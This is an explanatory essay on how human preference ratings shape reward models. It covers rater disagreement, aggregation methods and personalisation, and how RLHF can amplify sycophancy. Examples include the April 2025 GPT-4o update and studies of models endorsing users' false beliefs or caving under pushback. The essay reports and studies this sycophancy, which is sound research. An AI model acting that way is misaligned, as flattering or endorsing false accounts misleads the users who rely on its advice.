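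Pan and colleagues propose that rubric writers state a range of acceptable weights and that a judge declare a winner only when every weighting in the range gives the same result. Suppose the writers of a family advice rubric agree on a weight of 0.3 for clarity but can only narrow the weight of fairness to between 0.2 and 0.5. Answer A leads by 0.8 points at the lowest fairness weight and trails by 1.6 at the highest, so there is no winner. If the writers agree that fairness should have a weight of at least 0.35, answer B wins at every weight in the narrower range.

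A developer could leave undecided pairs out of the training data or send them to people who know more about such quarrels. Leaving them out would avoid hiding a value judgement in the reward, but the model would train on fewer of the conflicts between kindness and fairness that people often seek advice about.

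## What happens to the reward when raters disagree?

Raters also disagree with one another when kindness conflicts with fairness. In the example of the unpaid loan, 70% of raters chose the speech, but the resulting reward gap of 0.85 doesn't show why raters chose as they did. The 30% who chose the private talk may have clicked carelessly, come from families where a public row does lasting damage, or believed that it is always wrong to shame someone in front of their parents. A developer's response should depend on the reason. If raters were careless, the developer should collect more or better ratings. If their families differ, the model should be trained to ask about the user's family. If they hold different principles, someone has to decide which to follow.

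### Why raters split

People often disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, and were less consistent when they had found one answer only slightly better. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people gave each of four conversations a score out of 100 and ranked them in the same sitting, yet the conversation with the highest score came first in the ranking only 68.8% of the time.

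Some of these ratings may not express a preference at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) cites decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, apparently to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. In other cases, people form a preference on the spot from whatever comes to mind. A rater might choose the speech on Monday, just after an argument about money, and the private talk on Thursday. These unstable ratings still carry some information, because someone who would choose the speech three days out of four has a weak preference for it.

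When Ghafouri and colleagues left out inconsistent raters, the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Removing any group of raters would change some close majority votes, but average ratings also shifted by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale, which suggests that the inconsistent raters leaned in a particular direction and did not just add random noise.

Much disagreement is about taste. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Raters were divided on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, meaning that they favoured different answers and at least one had a strong preference. The researchers then looked for causes in a sample of 50 divided pairs from each dataset. In the MultiPref sample, length played a part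 in 38% of pairs, formatting in 20% and errors in only 14%. In the HelpSteer2 sample, the figures were 44%, 32% and 24%.

An unclear request contributed to about a fifth of the disagreements in each sample. Missing information similarly led to disagreement among the physicians who graded answers for HealthBench. Raters can also interpret the task differently. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another easy to act on. Each could give the same rating every time, so testing them twice wouldn't reveal the problem, but clearer instructions might.

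### What divided three psychiatrists

It is hard to tell from ratings alone whether raters disagree on principle, so Jafari and colleagues also interviewed their raters. The three psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes discussing the rubric and practising with it. Each then scored all 360 answers on mental health from 1 to 5 on eight factors, for a total of 8,640 ratings.

The researchers measured reliability mainly with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers:

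intraclass correlation = Va / (Va + Vr + Ve)

Here V stands for variance, a measure of how spread out the scores are. Va comes from differences between answers, Vr from some raters being stricter than others, and Ve from everything else, including raters liking different answers. A value of 1 means the raters always agree, and researchers commonly regard anything below 0.40 as poor agreement.

They also calculated Krippendorff's alpha:

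alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The disagreement expected by chance is how much raters' scores would differ if all the scores were shuffled among the answers. Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly, 0 when they agree no better than chance, and negative when they agree less than that. If one rater gives every answer a 4 and another gives every answer a 2, they disagree on every answer. With many answers, two scores drawn at random from all of theirs would differ only about half the time. Alpha is therefore about 1 − 1/0.5 = −1, although neither rater has been careless.

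| Factor | Intraclass correlation, one rater | Intraclass correlation, average of three | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
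| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |

The psychiatrists agreed least on boundaries, meaning how clearly an answer acknowledged the limits of an AI. Their interviews showed that they used different standards. One asked first whether an answer could hurt someone, and was satisfied with its boundaries if it suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Another cared most about whether people would go on to seek help, and worried about replies "so cold or generic that the person closes the chat". The third stressed cultural context and how little an AI knows about its users, and gave a high score for boundaries only if the answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Few answers did, so the third psychiatrist gave 92% of all answers a 2, including 96% of those that the first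 psychiatrist gave a 4.

The average of 4 and 2 is 3, a score that neither psychiatrist would have given. Jafari and colleagues argue that such averages are arithmetic compromises that match nobody's clinical judgement. Training, however, depends on how the average changes from one answer to the next. Suppose an explicit reminder raises the third psychiatrist's score from 2 to 4, while the first gives 4 with or without it. Their average rises from 3 to 4 solely because the stricter psychiatrist's score changed, and training pushes the model to add the reminder.

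The psychiatrists also disagreed more on some of the most dangerous subjects. A typical score was 0.598 points from the average of the three for answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm, and 0.461 for answers about attention-deficit disorder. Jafari and colleagues emphasise suicide and self-harm, but scores varied slightly more, by 0.602 points, for answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations. The gap between suicide and attention-deficit disorder is unlikely to be due to chance, though it is only about a seventh of a point.

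Jafari and colleagues call these results an existence proof, meaning that serious disagreement can occur even among trained experts with a shared rubric. The results don't show how often psychiatrists in general disagree. All three raters had trained in the United States, and they judged single answers rather than whole conversations. Each rater scored each answer only once, so we don't know how consistent their individual scoring was. The paper also describes 5 as the best score on every factor but later treats high harm scores as a sign of greater danger, which makes the two harm results hard to interpret.

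The statistics may also exaggerate the problem for a reward model trained on comparisons, because both count a consistently strict rater as a source of disagreement. If one psychiatrist scores every answer a point lower than another, the two will still prefer the same answer in any pair. Comparisons wouldn't remove the dispute over reminders, though, because the third psychiatrist would choose an answer for containing one and the first would not.

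### When more raters help

If raters' errors are independent, they tend to cancel out in an average. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k raters when a single rater has reliability r:

reliability of the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If a single rater's reliability is 0.3, ten raters together have a reliability of 3 / 3.7 = 0.81, while nine fall just short of 0.8. The same formula gives the table's second column. For boundaries, where r is 0.087, three raters reach only 0.22, and it would take 42 psychiatrists to reach 0.8.

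Random carelessness also does limited damage to the reward. Suppose that 20 of the 100 people rating the loan answers choose at random and the other 80 split 70–30 for the speech. The overall split becomes 66–34, and the gap in reward falls from 0.85 to 0.66, but the speech still gets the higher reward. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove more generally that if random influences affect the perceived value of every answer independently and in the same way, then under mild conditions the reward model ranks answers in the same order as their average value to raters.

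Careless errors aren't always random. A hurried rater may just choose whichever answer is longer, and a thousand raters doing this would train the reward model to strongly favor longer answers.

Adding raters can't settle a difference of principle either. Suppose half of the 42 psychiatrists share the first one's view of boundaries and half share the third's. Their scores for an answer with no reminder will average about 3, and hiring hundreds more won't change that. If the developer recruits from a clinic where three quarters hold the stricter view, the average will be 2.5. Both averages would be very stable, but they differ because of who was hired, and neither can be used to decide whether an AI ought to give the reminder.

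### Votes and benefits

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a rating but is missing from the reward model's data. It might be the rater's income, mood or idea of what "better" means. They imagine an assistant that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. Training on their preferences teaches the assistant to mention the grant less often. This spares most users a minor annoyance, but poorer students may never learn how they could afford college.

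Here is the same problem with invented numbers. Suppose 60% of people would gain 1 unit of benefit from answer A and nothing from answer B, while the other 40% would gain 5 units from B and nothing from A. If everyone votes for the answer that helps them, A wins by 60 to 40, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives it a lead of ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41. The average benefits point the other way:

answer A: 0.6 × 1 = 0.6

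answer B: 0.4 × 5 = 2.0

Collecting more votes wouldn't show which answer is better on average, because the same votes are compatible with either. If the 40% gained only 1 unit from B, they would vote as before, but B's average benefit would be 0.4 and A would be the better choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can reliably recover average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are.

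Asking raters for scores would capture some of the missing information, since the minority could give B a 95 and A a 20. But people use scales differently, and a group could exaggerate its scores to get its way. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that serving the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with three or more answers, a reward model ranks each answer by its Borda count, which is the average share of raters who prefer it to each alternative. This ranking can differ from the majority's. Suppose answer C advises the user to say nothing about the loan. 60% of raters like the speech best, then the private talk, then silence. The other 40% like the private talk best, then silence, then the speech.

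| Answer | Preferred to the speech | Preferred to the private talk | Preferred to silence | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (speech) | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B (private talk) | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C (silence) | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

If the reward model trains on equal numbers of each comparison, it gives the private talk the highest reward, about 0.31 above the speech. That gap predicts that 58% of raters prefer the private talk to the speech, when only 40% do. Ranking the private talk first may still be sensible, because no rater puts it last. But if silence is removed and raters compare only the other two answers, the speech gets the higher reward. A developer can therefore change the order of two answers by choosing what else to show raters.

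Raters can also change the result by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% who favour the speech falsely ranked the private talk last, the private talk's Borda count would fall to 40% and the speech would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this gives people a reason to misreport. A paid worker has little to gain from it, but an organised group of users might benefit.

### Keeping the disagreement in the data

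Developers often combine several people's labels into a majority verdict before training. Zhang and colleagues instead trained Bradley–Terry reward models on every label, but the gap between two answers' scores still didn't show which pairs had divided raters. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing, the models scored 0.44 on MultiPref and 0.49 on HelpSteer2 at identifying those pairs. A single score per answer can't capture disagreement, because the gap can be zero both when raters are indifferent between two answers and when they are strongly split.

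Model judges had the same weakness. On MultiPref, a judge picked a winner in 73.8% of the pairs people disagreed on and 73.1% of the pairs they agreed on. When a request was unclear, a judge also scored answers that covered several interpretations higher (8.48 out of 10 on average) than answers that asked the user to clarify (6.94). Answer B could lose points because it asks about the brother.

A reward model can instead predict a distribution of scores, which shows how much raters would differ as well as how highly they would rate an answer on average. In one version, from Siththaranjan and colleagues, the model predicts a mean m and a standard deviation s for each answer, and

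P(A preferred to B) = Φ((mA − mB) / √(sA² + sB²))

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. Zhang and colleagues' own versions of this approach scored between 0.58 and 0.65 at recognising divided pairs, which is better than guessing but far from reliable.

A developer then has to decide how to treat the spread in scores. One option is to reward an answer according to how its harsher critics would score it. Suppose the speech has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 2.0, while the private talk has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Although the speech has the higher mean, a cautious developer would favour the private talk, because the lowest tenth of scores would fall below −1.56 for the speech and below 0.16 for the private talk.

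Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this idea on data in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The reward models weren't given the criterion behind each choice. The researchers then had the models score pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher in 25.1% of pairs. A model that predicted a distribution of scores for each answer and compared answers by the low end did so in 13.4%, with only a small loss of accuracy in judging helpfulness.

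Telling people that they are being exploited may help some of them enormously and offend others. A cautious reward based on the harshest critics would discourage such advice, so the people it could help would be less likely to get it.

Jafari and colleagues would also keep the reasons for disagreement. They suggest asking experts to state their clinical approach before they begin and storing it with each rating. A crisis hotline could then give more weight to experts whose approach suits its callers. This choice is harder for a general assistant, because the next user might be in crisis or merely curious. Jafari and colleagues also recommend treating strong disagreement as a warning, so that the system behaves more conservatively or passes the case to a person.

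### Could raters talk it through?

Discussion among raters is most likely to help when they disagree because some of them have overlooked something. If one rater points out that the user has already tried talking to the brother twice, the others may change their minds for a good reason.

Jafari and colleagues doubt that discussion would have resolved the dispute among their psychiatrists. They argue that it might have produced conformity, and that agreeing on boundaries would have required someone to give up a defensible clinical philosophy. But the study did not test this, because the psychiatrists discussed only practice examples before they started and never tried to settle their differences afterwards.

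Discussion may work better if raters try to improve the answer instead of trying to agree on its score. One short sentence might satisfy the psychiatrist who wanted a reminder, and the other two might not mind it. They would still disagree about what an AI owes its users, but they would have an answer that all of them could accept. The same approach might help raters who disagree about the unpaid loan. They could draft advice that starts with a private talk and explains when a more public step would be justified.

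### Should each user have their own reward?

When people simply have different tastes, a model could learn each person's. Kirk and colleagues tested this with 530 people from the PRISM dataset, who returned two years after giving their original ratings. For each participant, the researchers compared four models:

- an ordinary Llama model
- a version trained on everyone's PRISM ratings together
- a version that also learned a small set of numbers representing that participant's preferences
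- a model given a written description of the participant

Without knowing which model was which, participants chose the individually trained model's opening answer 31.8% of the time, compared with 28.5% for the model trained on pooled ratings, 22.0% for the ordinary model and 17.7% for the one with a written description. The difference between the two trained models narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. After a longer conversation, participants scored the individually trained model only 1.46 points out of 100 higher than the pooled one. Most of the benefit therefore came from training on ratings from a varied group of people rather than from tailoring the model to each person.

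People's tastes had not simply changed in the meantime, since 92% agreed that the preferences they had written down in 2023 still described what they wanted. The difficulty may be a lack of data. Chen and colleagues also found stable differences between PRISM participants, especially in how much they valued length, but a typical participant had held only six conversations, too few to estimate those differences well. Personal information improved predictions of participants' choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of the whole group improved them by 1.11.

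Personalising could also reward models for giving users the agreement they want. In the PRISM-X experiment, a model judge scored the two trained models 0.50 points higher for sycophancy, on a scale from 1 to 10, than the models without that training. Participants' ratings rose by 2.25 points out of 100 for each extra point of sycophancy, after the researchers accounted for length and three other traits. But the 0.50-point difference covers the pooled and individual models together, so it doesn't show that individual training made sycophancy worse.

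Experiments that add personal information to a prompt provide more direct evidence. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) sent 14 models messages from invented users, designed to invite undeserved agreement. A model judge classified the answers, and the rate of inappropriate agreement rose by 6.97 percentage points when a profile of the user was placed directly before the message. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) reports that even basic demographic details made a model more open to the user's opinion in a debate. However, *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found no increase in sycophancy in GPT 5.1 when it had context about the user.

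Raters don't always prefer the more agreeable answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared preferred and rejected answers in three public datasets, and looked separately at messages in which the user made an unjustified moral or interpersonal claim. In Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions, raters preferred the more agreeable answer 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. In Community Alignment, whose raters were recruited from five countries to study their differing values, they preferred the less agreeable answer more often, by 2.3 points. The datasets also differ in their questions and instructions, so the contrast can't be attributed to the raters alone.

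If some people want agreement more than others do, their preferences partly offset each other when their ratings are pooled. A reward trained on one person's ratings lacks that check, so a user who likes being told that their brother is selfish would get a model trained to say it.

Developers could limit personalisation to matters that affect only the user. A model might learn that one person wants three sentences and another a full plan, and still ask both whether the brother has repaid the money. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* similarly argues that a model can adapt to how users see themselves and still give them constructive guidance.

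## How does training on these ratings change the advice a model gives?

Pooling many people's ratings may weaken a preference for answers that agree with the user without removing it. Training can turn even a slight preference into a strong tendency, because the model learns to give whichever answer scores higher rather than to give each answer as often as raters preferred it.

### How a small preference grows

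Suppose 55% of raters prefer advice that agrees with the user, and 45% prefer advice that questions the user's account. The Bradley–Terry formula turns this split into a reward gap of ln(0.55 / 0.45) = 0.20. Suppose also that the model agrees with users 30% of the time before this training.

Without any restraint, the model would end up agreeing every time, since agreement always earns 0.20 more. The penalty for moving away from the starting model prevents this. As agreeing answers become more common, the penalty on them grows, while questioning answers become rarer than they were and earn a small bonus. Training has nothing left to gain once both kinds of answer earn the same amount after the penalty. At that point,

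new odds of agreeing = starting odds × exp(reward gap / β)

where the odds are the probability of agreeing divided by the probability of not agreeing, and β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, the multiplier is exp(2) = 7.4. The starting odds are 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43, so the new odds are 3.17, which is a probability of 76%. As a check, agreeing answers now earn 0.20 − 0.1 × ln(0.76 / 0.30) = 0.107, and questioning answers earn 0 − 0.1 × ln(0.24 / 0.70), which is also 0.107.

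| Penalty strength (β) | Odds multiplied by | Answers that agree after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 54% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 76% |
| 0.05 | 54.6 | 96% |

The raters are the same in every row. With the weakest penalty, 45 of every 100 raters get the kind of answer they prefer only 4% of the time.

The calculation assumes that all agreeing answers earn one reward and all questioning answers another, that the reward model has learned the 55–45 split exactly, that there is no other reward signal, and that training continues until nothing more can be gained. Real training meets none of these conditions fully, so the percentages are not forecasts. They also depend on how often the model agreed before training. With β at 0.1, a model that agreed only 1% of the time would rise to 7%.

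### Do real ratings lean towards agreement?

In the 2023 paper *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues looked for such a preference in 15,000 comparisons from a dataset Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants. They had GPT-4 label how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and how well the answer matched the user's beliefs. They then estimated how much each feature affected raters' choices when the other features were equal.

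A single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by up to about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest features, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also helped an answer win. Six points is not negligible, since the invented raters leaned towards agreement by only five.

Sharma and colleagues also tested what happens when agreement and truth conflict. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space, and wrote prompts in which a user stated one and asked for a comment. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. But the bare corrections, such as "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me," were hardly helpful. When the correction included an explanation, it usually scored higher than the agreeing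 answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

Crowdworkers also usually preferred the explained correction and became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging someone else's mistaken belief, so they had no personal reason to defend it. However, they couldn't look anything up, and the researchers had picked each answer that agreed with the misconception from 4,096 attempts, to be as convincing as possible. Raters are unlikely to see such convincing false answers often, unless training makes models better at producing them.

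The researchers then used Claude 2's reward model to select answers and to train a model, with mixed results. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes several answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. With up to 32 answers to choose from, this made the model less likely to adopt a user's wrong guess about a fact or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model became more likely to repeat the mistake about the poet and to praise a text more warmly because the user liked it.

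Sharma and colleagues also got less sycophantic choices from the same reward model by placing a request for truthful answers before each conversation. The model could evidently distinguish sycophantic answers from truthful ones to some extent, but its normal scores didn't penalise sycophancy enough.

### Why training can push either way

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when training increases agreement with a user's false belief. For each question, agreement grows if the average of exp(reward / β) is higher for the starting model's agreeing answers than for its correcting ones, and shrinks if it is lower.

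When the penalty is strong, training in effect compares average rewards, but when it is weak, a few answers with very high rewards can determine the result. Suppose every answer that questions the speech at the family dinner scores 0.2. Nine in ten answers that support the speech score 0 and the tenth, an unusually stirring draft, scores 1, so supporting answers average 0.1. With β at 1, training lowers the share of supporting answers from 30% to 29%. With β at 0.1, it raises their share to 99%, and nearly all of them are versions of the stirring draft.

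The reward gap itself comes from raters' choices between agreeing and correcting answers, and the size of their majorities matters as well as the number. Imagine ten agreeing answers, each compared with the same correction. Raters narrowly prefer nine of them, by 55% to 45%, but only 5% prefer the tenth. The nine narrow wins are worth 0.20 each and the heavy defeat costs 2.94, so the average gap is

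(9 × 0.20 − 2.94) / 10 = −0.11

and a gentle round of training would reduce agreement, even though agreement won nine comparisons out of ten.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often the gap favours agreement in practice, using factual questions to which a user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of questions. When the researchers applied best-of-N sampling, agreement rose with the number of answers to choose from on those questions and fell on the rest.

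This helps explain how the same kind of training could make Claude 2 better in some ways and worse in others. But the questions had known answers. A reward model that has learned the capital of France can detect a wrong capital, but it has no comparable way to detect that the brother repaid the loan to his mother. Agreement could therefore earn the higher reward on a larger share of advice questions, but Shapira and colleagues didn't measure this.

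### How much agreement was there before the ratings?

Training multiplies the starting odds, so it can increase agreement only if the model already shows some. Two studies from October 2026 looked for this initial agreement in open models, whose developers publish copies, called checkpoints, from successive stages of training.

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 checkpoints from 30 model lineages. They gave each model a short account of something a person had done, inserted a verdict as if the model had already given it, and then had the user disagree. They measured how much more often the model abandoned the verdict after disagreement than after a neutral remark. In most lineages, models already gave way before post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to answer users and produce answers people prefer. Post-training then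 changed the rate by a median of 11 percentage points, upwards in some lineages and downwards in others.

Post-training much more clearly affected which questions a model gave way on. In one of Huang and Cai's accounts, a person deliberately bakes peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. When the user disagreed with the inserted verdict, the probability that the model Hermes-3 would reverse it rose from 12% to 94%. Models trained differently from the same starting point gave way on different accounts, so two models with the same average score could fail quite different users.

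In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice questions and reached a partly different conclusion. Before post-training, every model they tested already moved towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and moved further when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable source. But the models largely kept their own answers when a user merely objected. After post-training, all of them dropped their answers more often when a user objected.

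The two studies reach different conclusions about whether models give way to objections before post-training. Huang and Cai supplied the first verdict themselves, while Yao and colleagues let the models choose an answer. A model may respond differently to an objection when it chose the answer itself. Neither study separates the effect of people's ratings from the rest of post-training. The results make it unlikely that ratings are the only source of sycophancy, but ratings could still strengthen it.

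### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Shapira and colleagues suspect that ratings favour agreement most when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because that person may believe the mistake in the prompt. They haven't tested this, but the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks that OpenAI used in its GPT-4o update came from people rating answers to their own prompts.

OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday, 25 April 2025. By Sunday the model was clearly behaving badly. OpenAI says it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday night the company changed the model's hidden instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

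Before OpenAI released the update, its standard tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

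The trial with users was poorly suited to catching the problem because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between two answers, and how much people used the model. If people click thumbs-up on answers that agree with them, a model that has learned to agree will do well in the trial for the same reason it did well in training. The expert testers were a more independent check.

OpenAI's accounts are reliable on what it changed, what its tests found and when it withdrew the model, but its explanation of the cause is less certain. In its first short account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The fuller account of 2 May describes several changes, including new uses of feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together they may have caused the problem. It believed that the changes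 had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. Neither account reports testing the update without the thumbs ratings, which would have shown how much they contributed.

The explanation is at least arithmetically plausible, even if neither signal looks extreme on its own. Suppose the main signal scores questioning answers 0.10 higher than agreeing ones, while thumbs clicks score agreeing answers 0.20 higher. If β is 0.1 and the model initially agrees 30% of the time, training on the main signal alone would reduce agreement to 14%. Adding the clicks at equal weight would reverse the gap and raise agreement to 54%.

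### Correcting the reward

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount from the reward whenever an answer endorses a user's false belief. They prove how large the subtraction must be, at minimum, to prevent training from increasing agreement. In the 55–45 example the minimum is 0.20, which exactly cancels the raters' preference and leaves agreement at 30%. Of all the ways to prevent the increase, subtracting this minimum changes the rest of the model's behaviour least.

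The correction doesn't remove any agreement the starting model already had. Shapira and colleagues also support it only with a proof. They didn't train a model with it, although they cite an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. Developers would need a reliable way to detect agreement, and a model might learn during training to agree in ways the detector misses, such as leaving out the other side without openly endorsing the user's side.

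A harder problem for advice is that the penalty should apply only when the user is wrong. If the brother really is after his mother's savings, penalising agreement would train the model to doubt someone who is trying to protect her. Someone has to decide which accounts are false, but in most family quarrels the people who build the training data cannot know.

Anthropic tried a different correction, which avoids this problem by grading how the model behaves instead of whether the user is right. In *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), the company first looked for sycophancy in about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what they should do. A version of Claude graded the conversations and found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18%, compared with 9%, when users pushed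 back against Claude's advice, which they did most often in conversations about relationships.

Anthropic then wrote artificial relationship problems that imitated the ways users push back, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or giving a lot of one-sided detail. Claude wrote two answers to each problem, and another copy of Claude graded how well they followed the company's constitution. To test the result, the company had newer models continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships, and it was also less sycophantic on other subjects.

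Anthropic doesn't claim that the new training caused the improvement, because much else had changed between the two versions. The grader was also a model from the same family, so it could share the newer model's blind spots. One user asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy. An older model changed its answer under pressure, while Opus 4.7 said the texts weren't clingy but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

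After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to change its training and release process. It said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, add tests for sycophancy, and treat problems with a model's personality as a reason to delay a release, even when trial users liked the model.

### Are newer models less sycophantic?

Independent tests have produced mixed results. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) reports on a test of 38 models under social pressure. In one scene, a user wants praise for quitting a job to day-trade stocks. In another, a user begs for a backdated doctor's note. The oldest third of the models gave in 43% of the time, compared with 23% for models released since mid-2025.

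The companies' models also resisted in different ways. Anthropic's tended to name the user's feelings, warn of the consequences and offer an alternative. Google's referred to their own nature or rules three times as often as the average model. A user might well rate two refusals differently, even though the test counts both as resisting.

A Stanford study was less encouraging. Owen Queen and a colleague tested newer models for 50 weaknesses that researchers had described in earlier ones. According to Vladimir Gubailovsky's Russian article *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (2026; roughly, "AI models no longer make up references, but flatter more and more"), almost half had practically disappeared, but three had grown stronger, including the tendency to agree with users. Both findings could be true if newer models resist open pressure better but more readily accept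 a user's account when nobody is arguing.

Current models also differ widely. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) used AI models to score ten models' advice on personal and work conflicts for sycophancy. GLM 5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Doubao Seed 1.8 were among the most sycophantic, while Claude Opus 4.7, Kimi K2.6 and GPT 5.4 had lower or moderate scores. Scores were higher for personal conflicts than for work conflicts, which fits Anthropic's findings on relationship conversations.

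Test results may not match what people see in an app. Researchers usually send questions through an API, a connection meant for software, while apps add hidden instructions and filters. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) found that the way a model is accessed affects how much it flatters and accommodates its users.

### What would be lost without ratings?

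Training on ratings amplifies raters' preference for agreement, but it also amplifies their preferences for relevant, clear and truthful answers. Ratings helped turn GPT-3, which often ignored what people asked for, into a usable assistant. Even the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks were useful because, as OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A developer who stopped using ratings would lose an easy way to discover that advice was confusing, irrelevant or needlessly cold.

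Replacing human raters with written principles and AI judges might not remove the preference for agreement either. Anthropic trained Claude 2's reward model partly on AI judgements, though it used those to teach the model about harm and human judgements to teach it about helpfulness. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for training with explicit rules or AI oversight, but they didn't test whether such training produces less agreement.

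Developers could instead try to change what raters reward, by asking about long-term benefit or collecting ratings after people have seen the results of the advice. If just ten raters in every hundred switched from the agreeing answer to the questioning one, the 55–45 split would become 45–55. With β at 0.1, training would then reduce agreement from 30% to 5% instead of raising it to 76%.

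## Do independent judges agree with users' ratings?

Developers only need to change what raters reward if the ratings miss something that matters. To find out, researchers need independent judgement, which here means an assessment by someone who hasn't seen the ratings and has no stake in the answer. A sound check would follow these steps:

1. Sample answers from the whole range of ratings. If researchers look only at answers people liked, they can't tell whether judges would have thought less of the others.
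2. Hide who or what wrote each answer and how users rated it. The Swedish clinicians gave much lower empathy scores to answers they believed an AI had written.
3. Recruit judges who gain nothing from the result. That rules out the user who wants to give the speech at dinner, and also a columnist whose own reply is in the sample.
4. Ask the judges to record specific behaviours, such as whether an answer asks about the brother's side, before they give an overall verdict. Otherwise a halo effect may colour everything they record.
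5. Have at least two judges assess the same answers separately, and measure how far they agree.
6. Compare the judges' findings with the users' ratings.

The comparison comes last because judges who can't agree with one another can't show that users are wrong.

### Comfort and endorsement in 9,000 answers

In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) followed most of these steps, but with paid lay raters instead of users. They took 2,991 Reddit posts, half from venting forums and half from advice forums. GPT-5.6 Luna answered each post three times: without special instructions, as a close friend of the writer, and as the writer's therapist.

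The researchers worked with a clinical psychologist to define nine behaviours. For each one, a rater marks whether it is present in the answer and, if so, how strong it is, from 1 to 4. A statistical analysis sorted the nine into three groups:

- Soothe: treating the user's feelings as understandable, calming them, and affirming their worth
- Reframe: offering another interpretation, explaining some general psychology, and gently challenging the user's view of who is to blame
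- Endorse: agreeing with the user about what caused the problem or who is to blame, and raising the emotional temperature

In the family-dinner case, "your brother clearly doesn't respect you" would count towards Endorse, because it states another person's motive as fact.

Two model judges, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, scored 8,930 of the answers. Scores for how much an answer comforted the user (Soothe) and how much it endorsed their account (Endorse) were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.04.

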